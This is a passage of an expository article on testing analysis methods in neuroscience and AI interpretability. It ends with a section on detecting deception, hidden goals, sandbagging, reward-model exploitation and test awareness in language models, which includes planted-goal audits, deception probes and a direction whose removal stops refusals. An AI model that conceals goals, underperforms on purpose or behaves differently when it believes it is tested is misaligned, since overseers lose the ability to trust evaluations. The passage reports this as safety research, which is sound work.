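The standard analyses would tend to miss an adder for the same reason that spike-triggered covariance misses a cell that responds to an even number of dark pixels. The sum digit of a one-bit adder is 1 when an odd number of its three inputs are 1, so with random inputs, comparing the sum digit with one input at a time would show no relationship. Someone looking for an adder could test whether three signals together determine a fourth. The chip's 3,510 transistors form about 7.2 billion sets of three, but the wiring diagram would rule out nearly all of them.

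Jonas and Kording also wrote that better theories could have helped. But people who look for adders already know how computers work, and the range of possible theories about the brain is vast. Krauss and Schilling don't think that testing one verbal hypothesis after another would be enough either. They cite Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, who warned in 1973 that "you can't play 20 questions with nature and win". They advise building models that can perform the task, and then comparing them with the brain. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) concludes from the chip study that neuroscience lacks a theory of how structure produces function.

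*Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits* (2021) takes up Jonas and Kording's challenge in a real animal, the fruit fly. It starts from the hypothesis that a circuit of fewer than a hundred neurons, which tracks the direction the fly is facing, is a ring attractor. In a ring attractor, neurons that represent different headings form a ring and sustain a single patch of activity at the current heading. The paper works out the circuit's effective layout from its neurons and connections, then uses a computer to find connection strengths that make it behave as a ring attractor. This shows that the circuit could work that way, but not that the fly uses those strengths, since quite different settings can produce the same behavior, as they do in the crab's stomach circuit.

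### A second attempt on the same chip

Wang and Kording (2022), in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, returned to the 6502 to ask how well an analyst could tell, from recordings alone, which transistors influence which.

The wiring diagram shows which transistors are connected but not which one affects the other, so the researchers had to intervene to find out. They changed the state of one transistor at a time and recorded whether any others changed within half a clock cycle. They repeated this at 320 moments, skipping transistors that behaved identically to another.

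A transistor's influence on others depended on when it was changed. Changing transistor 452 affected many others at one point in the run, several at an earlier point, and hardly any before that. Transistor 134 affected no others at the moment tested, although wires connect it to the rest of the circuit. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024), a review that lists the chip among its test cases, also notes that the physical connections were not enough to determine the causes and effects.

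Wang and Kording then tested several standard methods on recordings of the undisturbed chip. They also trained a neural network to recognize causal pairs. They gave it the true answers for half of the transistors, then tested it on the other half, using recordings from times not included in the training data. Each method ranked the pairs by how likely they were to be causal. Its score is the average precision of that ranking, which is 1 if all the causal pairs come first.

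| Method | Donkey Kong | Pitfall | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Granger causality | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Trained network | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

Only about 300 of the 36,000 pairs in the first stretch of the recordings were causal, so a random ranking would score about 0.01. Granger causality scored higher and so extracted some information, but most of the links inferred from it would be false.

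Another common score, the probability that a causal pair ranks above a non-causal one, makes the same result look much better. For Granger causality on Donkey Kong, it was 0.81. But a method that detects 80 percent of 300 causal pairs and wrongly flags 20 percent of the other 35,700 would report 240 true links and 7,140 false ones.

The trained network did far better, and it kept its advantage on two games it had not been trained on. However, its training required thousands of correct answers from the same chip, which the researchers could get only by intervening. Training such a network for a brain would require many interventions in that brain or a similar one. Even a complete list of causal pairs would not explain how the chip adds, just as the wiring diagram does not.

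Jonas told Communications of the ACM that he hoped to extend the analysis to much larger processors. Others have proposed a different kind of test system.

### Testing the tools on artificial networks

*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) argues that trained networks are better than a microprocessor for testing neuroscience methods. Their units add up weighted inputs in parallel, roughly as neurons do, and their activity resembles recordings from several brain areas. They don't have to work like a brain as long as they meet the assumptions of the method under test. If an analysis fails, researchers can't blame an unrecorded input, as neuroscientists often do. But some tools, including those for studying rhythms and local field potentials, don't suit ordinary artificial networks.

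Nobody knows in advance what algorithm a trained network has learned. Lindsay considers this an advantage, because people who know the right answer may steer an analysis toward it without noticing, and because a method can reveal a mechanism that nobody had thought of. Instead of checking a method against a known answer, she proposes judging it by whether it leads to predictions that further experiments confirm. From worst to best, its results can be impossible to interpret, offer some intuition without suggesting an experiment, suggest an experiment, or lead to predictions that hold up.

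Lindsay's example is a network that recognizes handwritten digits in noisy images. An analyst might find that some patterns of activity vary with the digit and others with the type of noise. This suggests that the network keeps information about the digit separate from information about the noise, and that removing the noise patterns from its activity should help it recognize digits. If it does, the method earns the highest grade for that network. Lindsay wants researchers to choose the methods and networks beforehand and report every result, so that failures don't go unreported.

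Her standard requires more than decoding, which only finds the patterns. But a successful prediction supports a hypothesis only if rival hypotheses predict something different, and it doesn't reveal what the analysis missed. Jonas and Kording had the chip's design, so they could see that their Granger analysis had missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. To test an analysis this way on artificial networks, researchers need a network whose mechanism they know, as Han and colleagues knew the architecture of their targets.

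## Artificial networks with every part open to inspection

Researchers can record and change every part of an artificial network, as Jonas and Kording could with their chip, and they have a few advantages that the chip study lacked. Chris Olah, who reverse-engineers networks, lists several in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), a short note on the ways his work is easier than a neuroscientist's.

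### What full access provides

Olah can record how every unit in a network responds to millions of images, without noise, and return later to the same unchanged units. He also has the weights, so he knows whether each connection excites or inhibits and how strongly. Image networks often have few distinct units because engineers apply the same weights at every position in the image. Olah puts human V1 at about 150 million neurons. The early layers of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, have only about 1,000 units if we count copies at different positions as one unit, so a small team can look at each of them.

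Interventions are easy to make and undo. Olah cites researchers who silenced some units in an image-generating network to remove trees from its pictures, and others who stopped a game-playing network from detecting one enemy while leaving its other skills intact. In 2021, Nick Cammarata and colleagues wrote a replacement for a large part of an image network by hand and inserted it into the original. This was a form of the replacement test described earlier, with a substitute whose workings its makers understood.

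Laboratories can also study copies of the same network. Olah and his collaborators describe unit 447 in one layer of InceptionV1 as a car detector, and other laboratories can examine that same unit, whereas a neuroscientist who reports an interesting neuron soon loses access to it.

Two further kinds of data have no real counterpart in neuroscience. One is the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each activation and weight, which a computer can calculate in a single backward pass through the network. The other is the training history. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that researchers can record every weight, activation, gradient and error while a network learns, and that they already know the equations that govern the learning. They think the obstacle to a theory is the complexity of these systems rather than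 a lack of visibility into them.

Outsiders have this access only when a developer publishes a model's weights.

### Which difficulties remain

| Difficulty in neuroscience | In artificial networks |
|---|---|
| Recordings contain noise | Gone, apart from rounding errors |
| Electrodes reach only some cells | Gone for units, but nobody can try every input |
| A lesion can harm nearby tissue and is often permanent | Gone, since researchers can reload the weights |
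| No two brains are the same | Gone for copies, but separately trained networks differ |
| It is unclear which parts to treat as units | Remains |
| Other parts compensate for damage | Remains, but researchers can measure it |
| Several explanations fit the same data | Remains |

A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments can receive about 10⁴⁷ different prompts that are ten of these pieces long. He and colleagues therefore note that researchers have to use samples of prompts to study even a model with published weights.

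The individual units of a network are often poor units of analysis. In their survey *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several, possibly unrelated, concepts. They define a feature as a direction in activation space, so a feature can be spread over many units. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) reports that the principal components of AlexNet's activations are much easier to interpret than its units and strongly affect the network's behavior. But principal components are the directions of greatest variance, so they can miss an important feature that varies little, like the hard feature in Lampinen and colleagues' networks.

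Researchers who study language models often focus on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier words to later ones. A model has dozens to thousands of them.

### Activation patching on a small example

Activation patching replaces part of a network's activity in one run with activity from another run. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes three runs.

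The clean run uses a prompt that the model handles well, such as "Mary and John met at the park, and John handed the ball to". The model continues with "Mary", and the researcher saves every activation. The corrupt run uses a prompt that lacks the relevant signal or reverses it. In this example, changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes the model continue with "John". In the patched run, the researcher repeats one of these prompts but replaces a single component's activation with the one it had on the other prompt. Everything after that component then computes as usual.

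Suppose two heads, P and Q, each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupt one, and the model answers "Mary" if the sum of their outputs reaches a threshold.

| Run | P | Q | Answer if the threshold is 1 | Answer if the threshold is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | Mary | Mary |
| Corrupt | 0 | 0 | John | John |
| Clean, with P from the corrupt run | 0 | 1 | Mary | John |
| Corrupt, with P from the clean run | 1 | 0 | Mary | John |

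The third row tests whether the model needs P, and the fourth tests whether P is enough. With a threshold of 1, P is enough but not needed, because Q alone is also enough. With a threshold of 2, P is needed but not enough. A researcher who patched in only one direction would miss P in one of the two models.

Setting P to zero is the closest thing to a lesion, but a real head may never output zero, so the rest of the network may react in unusual ways. Patching has the advantage of using a value that the head does produce on the other prompt, and it changes little except the information under study. Bayat Makou and colleagues warn that the choice between zero, an average and a value from another prompt can change which circuit a researcher finds.

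An interchange intervention uses the same operation to test a hypothesis about the network's algorithm. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks that unit H holds the sum of the first two. The base input is 1, 2, 3 and the donor input is 4, 0, 7. On the donor input H should hold 4, so copying H's activation into the base run should give an output of 4 + 3, or 7. If H instead holds the sum of the last two numbers, the output will be 1 + 7, or 8. The researcher has to choose a donor that gives different outputs under the two hypotheses, because with a donor such as 4, 5, 6 the output would be 12 under both.

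Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and donor pairs for which the output matches the prediction. If it is 1 for every intermediate step of an algorithm, the network's output changes exactly as that algorithm's would.

Testing components one at a time is slow, since even a model with 1.4 billion parameters can have about 80,000 connections between heads and other components. A faster method uses gradients to estimate the effect of a patch as the slope times the change in activation. This estimate can be badly wrong. If the output is relu(x − 1) and a patch changes x from 0 to 3, the estimated effect is zero because the slope at 0 is zero, but the output rises by 2. Averaging the slope over points between the two values gives the right answer in this example. But when Bayat Makou and colleagues used this averaging method to choose circuits in language models, the circuits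 recovered only 2 to 15 percent of the accuracy of the larger models. Circuits of the same size that they found by patching connections one by one recovered 79 to 99 percent.

### Self-repair after ablation

Kevin Wang and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. A few heads near the end of the model copy the right name into the answer. When the researchers ablated these heads, the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names fell by only about 5 percent, because other heads that had contributed little before copied the right name instead.

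Thomas McGrath and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a larger model and called it the Hydra effect. It occurred even though the model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts during training and so might be expected to produce backups. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda (2024) ablated single heads in several families of models on ordinary text. Later parts usually made up for some of the loss, but the amount varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the loss.

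The finches that lost Nif took hours or days to recover, while their neurons adjusted. A language model compensates within a single run, without any change to its weights, because its later parts compute on different input. For example, suppose the output is A + B, where B = relu(2 − A). When A is 3, B is 0 and the output is 3. If a researcher sets A to 0, B rises to 2 and the output falls only to 2, so A seems to contribute 1, although it supplied all 3.

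Full access lets the researcher measure the repair by setting A to 0 while holding B at its original value of 0. The output then falls to 0, which shows that A contributed 3 directly and that B had compensated for 2 of that. To do the same, a physiologist would have to hold every later cell in the brain at its pre-lesion activity.

### All the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks so small that a computer could work through the candidate explanations. One network had two inputs, two layers of three units and one output, and computed exclusive-or perfectly. The researchers looked for explanations made of logic gates, using the field's two common strategies.

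In the first approach, researchers look for a circuit and then interpret it. They counted a circuit as perfect if it gave every correct answer with the rest of the network removed. They then tried to label each of its units as a logic gate. A unit with activations of 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four inputs could be "or" if the threshold for "true" is between 0 and 1, or "and" if it is between 1 and 2. They kept a label only if the activations in the next layer were consistent with it.

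The second strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for units that carry its intermediate values. A match counts as perfect if every interchange intervention gives the output the algorithm predicts.

| What might have been unique | What the search found |
|---|---|
| The circuit | 85 perfect circuits |
| The interpretation of a given circuit | 536 on average |
| The algorithm | Both of the algorithms tried were a perfect match |
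| The location of a given algorithm | 159 perfect matches for the two algorithms together |

Larger networks had many more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. These figures are underestimates, because the researchers left out the denser circuits and any gate spread over several units.

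Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues also found many explanations in a larger network they trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, with 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Some of these circuits may coexist in the same network. The test shows that a circuit could perform the task alone, but not that the whole network relies on it, so a main route and a backup would both pass. The conflict between the two algorithms is harder to explain this way, because both matched the results of interventions on the intact network.

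### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the same problem in five language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a series of random words. After A B C D, some other words, and then A B C again, the correct next word is D. The task was always the same, but the researchers varied how common the words were in Pythia's training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control.

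They found circuits with an automated method called ACDC, which starts with all the connections and removes each one that barely changes the output when patched. They ran it three times for each of the five conditions in each model, using new words each time, which produced 75 circuits.

The circuits looked quite different from one another. In the largest model, they kept about 3 percent of the connections. Two circuits from the same band shared an average of 38.5 percent of their combined connections, compared with 36.6 percent for two from different bands. Circuits found with rarer words reached 92 percent accuracy on more common words, while circuits found with more common words reached only 72 percent on rarer ones. Taken alone, these results might suggest that the model handles rare words with a separate mechanism.

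The researchers argue that it doesn't. In the largest model, they took the connections that appeared in all five conditions and added those that appeared in only one band. This raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 on the other conditions, so the "rare-word" connections were almost as useful for common words. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' performance. When they swapped activations between bands in these models, the output followed the donor at least 94 percent of the time.

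Repeated runs within a single band showed the same pattern. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 percent of the connections appeared in all three runs, yet each circuit worked about as well on the data from another run as on its own. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that ACDC picks one circuit from a set of interchangeable ones. The connections shared by all conditions include most of a known copying mechanism, in which some heads register which word came before each word, and others use this to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it.

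They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another, and used ablation to confirm that the two rules relied on different components. With the same procedure, they then found circuits that differed in function as well as in connections.

The way researchers score a circuit can hide this variety. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. In the largest Pythia model, doing so raised the accuracy of the shared core by 85 percentage points.

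"One mechanism" here means that the models copy rare and common words in the same way. More than one explanation of that copying could still pass Méloux and colleagues' tests. The Pythia study confirms that a real language model can have many valid circuits for one task, but it didn't search for rival algorithms. It also compared connections between whole components, so it could have missed differences between features inside a component. Copying is a simple task, though a smaller trial on subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

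### Circuit sizes and what a certificate asserts

Separately trained models can differ in a way that is harder to dismiss than differences between circuits in one model, which may be interchangeable. He and colleagues measured how many components a model needs to carry an answer. They replaced the activations of a set of components with those from a donor input and counted a success if the model then gave the donor's answer. The circuit size is the number of components in the smallest set whose success rate exceeds a threshold.

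Thirty small recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, were trained to track whether a sequence of digits contained an odd number of ones. All 30 were perfectly accurate. With a threshold of 90 percent, ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

He and his colleagues then used the sentences about Mary and John to compare GPT-2 small with five models of the same design, which another group had trained on the same text from different random starting points. All six were at least 98.9 percent accurate. GPT-2 small needed three heads, and each of the others needed two.

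| Model | Best single head | Best pair | Best set of up to three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% |
| Seed 49 | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% |
| Seed 81 | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% |

The table shows how much circuit size depends on the threshold. At 95 percent, seed 49 needs three heads and seed 81 still needs two, but at 90 percent the two models seem alike. The contrast with GPT-2 small depends less on the threshold, because its best pair of heads succeeds less than half the time. Circuit size can also change during training. In one model, the size at the 95 percent threshold went from two heads to three and back over the second half of training, while accuracy stayed between 97.3 and 99.2 percent.

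In these models the researchers could try all the relevant sets of heads on a fixed collection of prompts. For larger models they designed a test that works on samples. They audited seven models with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters on up to three tasks: the sentences about names, recalling a country's capital, and multiple-choice questions. A search proposed promising sets of heads, and the researchers wrote down each claim and the number of interventions they expected to need before testing it on new prompts. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each.

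Such a certificate states that, for some set of at most k heads, replacing their outputs with the ones they had at the last word of a donor prompt makes the model prefer the donor's answer on more than a stated share of the prompt pairs that the task generates. If this claim is false, the procedure certifies it at most 5 percent of the time.

The certificate doesn't show what the heads compute, and other sets may work equally well. It covers only prompts built in the same way as those in the test. It also doesn't show whether a smaller set would work, which takes many more interventions to determine. A single working pair proves that two heads are enough, but to show that no pair works, the researchers had to rule out every pair, which took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions per model. They succeeded with all 118 claims of this kind that they tested. Recalling capitals took exactly two heads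 in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and exactly three in both a smaller and a larger model of the same family.

Researchers usually measure each set's success rate on a batch of prompts and report the best. With hundreds of sets, one is likely to do well by luck. He and his colleagues found that this practice accepted 38 percent of claims that were false by half a percentage point when it used 100 prompts, and 16 percent when it used 2,000.

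They used the same method on refusals. In five models, they certified that, more than 90 percent of the time, removing a single direction from the activations stops the model from refusing a harmful request. The models refused 65 to 91 percent of these requests before the removal and at most 1.4 percent after it. Adding a direction of this kind made them refuse nearly all harmless requests. These refusals therefore depend on one direction, but the certificate doesn't establish whether that direction represents harm, certain words or signs that the model is being tested.

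### Networks compiled from known programs

Lindsay preferred to test methods on networks whose algorithm nobody knows. Other researchers start from a known algorithm so they can give a method a definite score. Gail Weiss and colleagues (2021) designed RASP, a programming language whose operations a transformer can carry out, and David Lindner and colleagues (2023) wrote Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights.

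Compiled networks are unrealistically tidy, with most weights at zero and each variable in its own place. Rohan Gupta and colleagues (2024) therefore trained more ordinary-looking networks to follow a known program. During training, they used interchange interventions to make certain parts behave like the corresponding steps of the program and kept the other parts from affecting the output.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) used both techniques to test a method for checking whether two networks use the same algorithm without having to identify it. They wrote six programs that decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four sort the numbers and check the result, and two look for duplicates by counting. From each program they made 100 networks, all at least 96 percent accurate.

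Their method makes variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its answers. It then measures whether a variant's activations are closer to those of its parent or to those of the other network. If the two networks work the same way, a variant should be closer to its parent about half the time, and the score is near 1. If the variants are always closer to their own parent, the score is 0.

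Pairs of networks made from the same program scored high, while pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01. Pairs made from different sorting programs averaged 0.43, so the score also reflected similarity between related programs. On the Mary and John task, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but 0.13 between the two families. This fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

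That is better than Han and colleagues did when they tried to identify architectures from similarity scores, perhaps because Sun and Toneva compare each network with variants of itself as well as with competing networks. But for a pretrained model, researchers must first find the circuit to know which parts they can safely alter. If they get the circuit wrong, the variants may not share the model's algorithm.

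### Sparse autoencoders and random baselines

The most popular remedy for polysemantic units is the sparse autoencoder. It is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations, h, as a longer list of features, f, and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

f = relu(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

In its basic form, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

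The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalizes features for being active, so that only a few are active at a time.

Suppose a layer has two activations but represents three things: legal text as (1, 0), French as (−0.5, 0.87) and music as (−0.5, −0.87). The first activation changes for all three, so it has no single meaning. An autoencoder with one feature for each direction can separate them. To compute a feature, it multiplies each activation by the corresponding number in the feature's direction, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. For legal text, the three features come out as 1, 0 and 0. For a French legal text, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the legal and French features each come out as 0.5 instead of 1. The method therefore works best when few features occur together.

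Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) used this method to turn 512 units of a small language model into 4,096 features, and people found the features much easier to interpret than the units. Researchers have since trained autoencoders on far larger models. But nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers can't easily tell whether an autoencoder has found them.

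One way to check the method is to apply it to models that have learned nothing. Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with random weights, and automated scoring rated the features about as interpretable as those from trained models. This can happen because every word enters a model as its own list of numbers, so even a random network can have a feature that responds to one particular word. Such a feature is easy to label. A high interpretability score is therefore no evidence that the autoencoder has found anything the model learned.

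Anton Korznikov and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they constrained the features' directions or activation patterns to random values.

| Test | Ordinary autoencoder | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Reading out a variable from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing the model's output as intended | 0.72 | 0.73 |

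They also tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features. The autoencoders accounted for 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 9 percent of the features. As with the regressions on visual cortex and the simulated fish, predicting activity well did not mean finding what produced it.

Chance also affects which features an autoencoder finds. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations from the model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features shared only about 30 percent of them.

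Individual features can still be useful despite these results. A researcher can test a feature by intervening on it, however it was found, and the artificial data may be unlike a real model's activations. But the results undermine the idea that an autoencoder finds a network's natural units. They also suggest that researchers who report a score for a set of features should report the score for a random set too.

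### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues write that people in the field tend to assume a behavior has only one mechanistic explanation, and they consider whether it matters that current tests don't guarantee a unique explanation.

On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues illustrate this with a dispute over a method that searches for directions to patch. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues (2023) showed that such a patch can work by activating a normally dormant pathway, so the output changes as predicted but for the wrong reason. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues (2024) replied, in part, that the resulting explanation still predicts and controls the model's behavior. Physicists have long accepted a similar situation in classical mechanics, where two formulations start from different quantities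 and make identical predictions.

People who want an explanation to describe what actually happens inside a network can't accept two that conflict, so they need stricter tests. Preferring the simplest explanation isn't enough, because several were equally simple in Méloux and colleagues' networks, and it would be odd to reject one explanation because it involves one more unit than another. Méloux and colleagues think it more promising to require that an explanation cover all the network's internal states and give a reason for every part left out. They also mention a proposal by Martina Vilas and colleagues, modeled on cognitive neuroscience, to trust an explanation more as it passes several different kinds of test. There may be no set of realistic tests that leaves only one explanation.

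How much this matters depends on the claim. Finding one working pair of heads establishes that "some pair of heads is enough", however many others exist. "This assistant's refusals do not depend on signs of a test" is harder to establish. An explanation that leaves out such signs isn't enough if another that includes them fits the same evidence. The investigator doesn't have to settle on a single explanation, but does have to rule out every one that would make the claim false, and a D\* above zero makes this possible.

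Under the pragmatic view, researchers also need to choose carefully which predictions count. Two explanations can agree on every prompt in a test set but disagree on other kinds of prompts. Similarly, the two relu networks for exclusive-or agree on every combination of 0 and 1 but give different answers at one half.

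## Evidence about deception, hidden goals and awareness of being tested

A record of a model's responses may not reveal three things that concern AI developers: whether the model has a hidden goal, whether it internally represents the truth when it makes a false statement, and whether its behavior changes when it classifies its situation as a test.

A model with a hidden goal may act on it only in rare circumstances. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained one model to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and to behave normally with everyone else. A tester who never claims to work at Anthropic will see nothing unusual. Asking the model about its goals may not help either, because it can also be trained to deny them.

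*Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) treats deception as intentionally giving someone a false belief, so a false statement alone is not enough. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia may have learned the wrong answer, or it may represent Canberra as the right one and say Sydney anyway, and its output is the same in both cases.

Test-dependent behavior is hard to detect because nearly everything a developer records before release comes from some kind of test. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside tester of Claude Sonnet 4.5, couldn't rule out that awareness of being tested partly explained the model's low rates of deception. Anthropic withheld Claude Haiku 4.5's full results from scenarios designed to tempt a model into blackmail or murder. In a passage quoted on Simon Willison's blog, the company says it didn't trust the results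 to represent behavior in a real situation of that kind because the model often mentioned being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment for the same reason.

### From an observation to a mechanism

Hu and colleagues divide the inference from observations to a mechanism into five steps. Here they are for a model that may be lying.

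| Step | Question | A possible answer for a suspected lie |
|---|---|---|
| Explanatory object | Should we study units, directions, circuits or something else? | One direction separates lies from honest statements better than any single unit |
| Use | Does the model use the information we can decode? | Changing the activity along that direction changes what the model states |
| Causal role | What does this part do? | It makes the model withhold an answer it represents as true, and doesn't just change its tone |
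| Organization | How do the parts depend on each other? | Some parts represent the true answer, and others stop it from reaching the output |
| Invariance | What stays the same in other conditions and other models? | The account also holds for new topics and after further training |

The steps on use and causal role apply distinctions familiar from probes and lesions. But the choice of what to study, such as single cells or a population, also needs evidence. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode features of a task from a population of cells after excluding the cells that were individually selective for those features. A study of only the selective cells would have missed the information in the rest of the population.

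As an example of invariance, Hu and colleagues cite circuits in language models whose algorithm stayed fairly consistent during training while the components that carried it out changed. A claim about such an algorithm may apply to a retrained model even if a claim about particular attention heads does not. Researchers can take the steps in any order and return to earlier ones, and each result depends on how they measured it.

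In 2024, Martina Vilas and colleagues proposed trusting explanations that pass several kinds of test. Hu and colleagues regard this proposal as a high-level conceptual framework and argue that the field still lacks a general logic for getting from results to claims. The two proposals are compatible. Under either, five probes that all decode the same information would add little to a single probe, because they are all the same kind of test. Applying Hu and colleagues' steps also shows that an intervention is missing.

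### Audits of planted goals

Researchers rarely know what goals an ordinary model has. To test auditing methods, they plant a goal in a model, ask auditors who don't know the goal to find it, and compare the auditors' answers with the goal they planted.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They trained it on documents describing invented errors, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and rewarded it for exploiting most of them. The model also exploited errors it had only read about, which suggests it had learned a general goal and not just a list of habits. The researchers then trained it to conceal this goal.

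Four teams investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only send prompts and read the answers, and it failed. The exercise doesn't show how much the internal tools contributed, because the successful teams could also search the training documents, which described the errors outright.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested auditors on a different kind of concealment, in which a model deliberately does badly on tests of its abilities. One team prepared ten models, and another tried to work out which of them were underperforming but couldn't do so reliably. Several internal methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, later looked promising, but the researchers tried them only after learning which models were underperforming. They warn that these later results aren't strong evidence that the methods would have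 worked in the game. They also couldn't estimate a detection rate because there was only one team of auditors.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced human auditors with an AI agent so that they could repeat each audit many times. They made 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviors. The agent could chat with a model and use one additional tool before submitting ten guesses about the planted behavior. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

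| Tool, in addition to chat | Needs internal access? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the model continues raw text outside the chat format | No | 58.0% |
| User sampling: the model writes the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| Prefilling: the agent supplies the first words of the model's answer | No | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering: the tool adds a direction associated with honesty to the activations | Yes | 22.3% |

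The three most successful tools used a second language model to write many different prompts. Without it, they did no better than chat alone. Honesty steering did worse than chat, partly because steered models often falsely confessed to misbehavior and the agent wasted time investigating these confessions.

Success depended heavily on how the researchers trained the models. Some models learned their behavior from documents that described it, and others from sample conversations that demonstrated it. All of them then learned not to confess, either by imitating answers that revealed nothing or through a stronger method that also penalized confessions. On document-trained models, internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent when the training against confession was weaker, but lowered it by 3.5 percentage points when it was stronger. On conversation-trained models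 with the stronger training, no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

One planted behavior was skepticism about laws to regulate AI. In one version of the model with this behavior, the agent found it in one of 16 audits with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's features were about AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. But text completion and prefilling, which don't require internal access, each led to success in 15 audits of the same model. Another model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. Its features were about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent saw these features but didn't form the right hypothesis from them, and asked only generic questions about coding.

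A successful audit of this kind identifies a behavior. In terms of Hu and colleagues' steps, the auditor then knows what a mechanism would have to explain, but does not yet know what the mechanism is.

In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers planted three objectives in each of two models: to promote an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, to advocate Ptolemy's epicycles, and to bring up the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They compared activations on prompts that elicited an objective with those on control prompts and found features whose most strongly activating examples named the objective. Suppressing these features reduced the average score for expressing the objectives from 1 to 0.

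The features therefore affect the model's output, but their role is less clear. Suppressing them only while the model processed the prompt had no effect, so they seem to matter while it generates its response. A feature that helps produce the words "Lunaria Mousse" would give this result whether or not the model represents a goal of promoting the dessert. The researchers also knew which prompts elicited each objective, which an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know.

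Planted behaviors may be easier to audit than behaviors that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training on a narrow behavior changes a small and readable part of a model's representations. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), it is unclear whether a tool that helps auditors find planted behaviors would also help them find naturally occurring ones.

### Probes trained to detect deception

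To build a deception probe, researchers record a model's activations during honest and dishonest statements and fit a classifier to tell the two apart. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained classifiers on a model's activations to distinguish true statements from false ones, with 71 to 83 percent accuracy depending on the model. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then found that such probes can fail on simple negations of the kinds of statements they were trained on.

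A probe can fail this way if it detects something that usually accompanies truth. Suppose it measures how often similar sentences appear in ordinary text. "Paris is in France" is common and "Paris is in Japan" is rare, so the probe would classify both correctly. But "Paris is not in Japan" is also rare, so the probe would misclassify it as false.

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research reported better results on new kinds of cases. They trained probes on simple examples, such as a model stating facts under instructions to be honest or dishonest. They then tested the probes on more realistic scenarios, in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on a test. A deceptive response scored higher than an honest one 96 to 99.9 percent of the time, depending on the scenario. At a threshold that flagged 1 percent of ordinary conversations,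 the probe flagged 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive responses. The researchers still considered this performance too weak for a robust defense.

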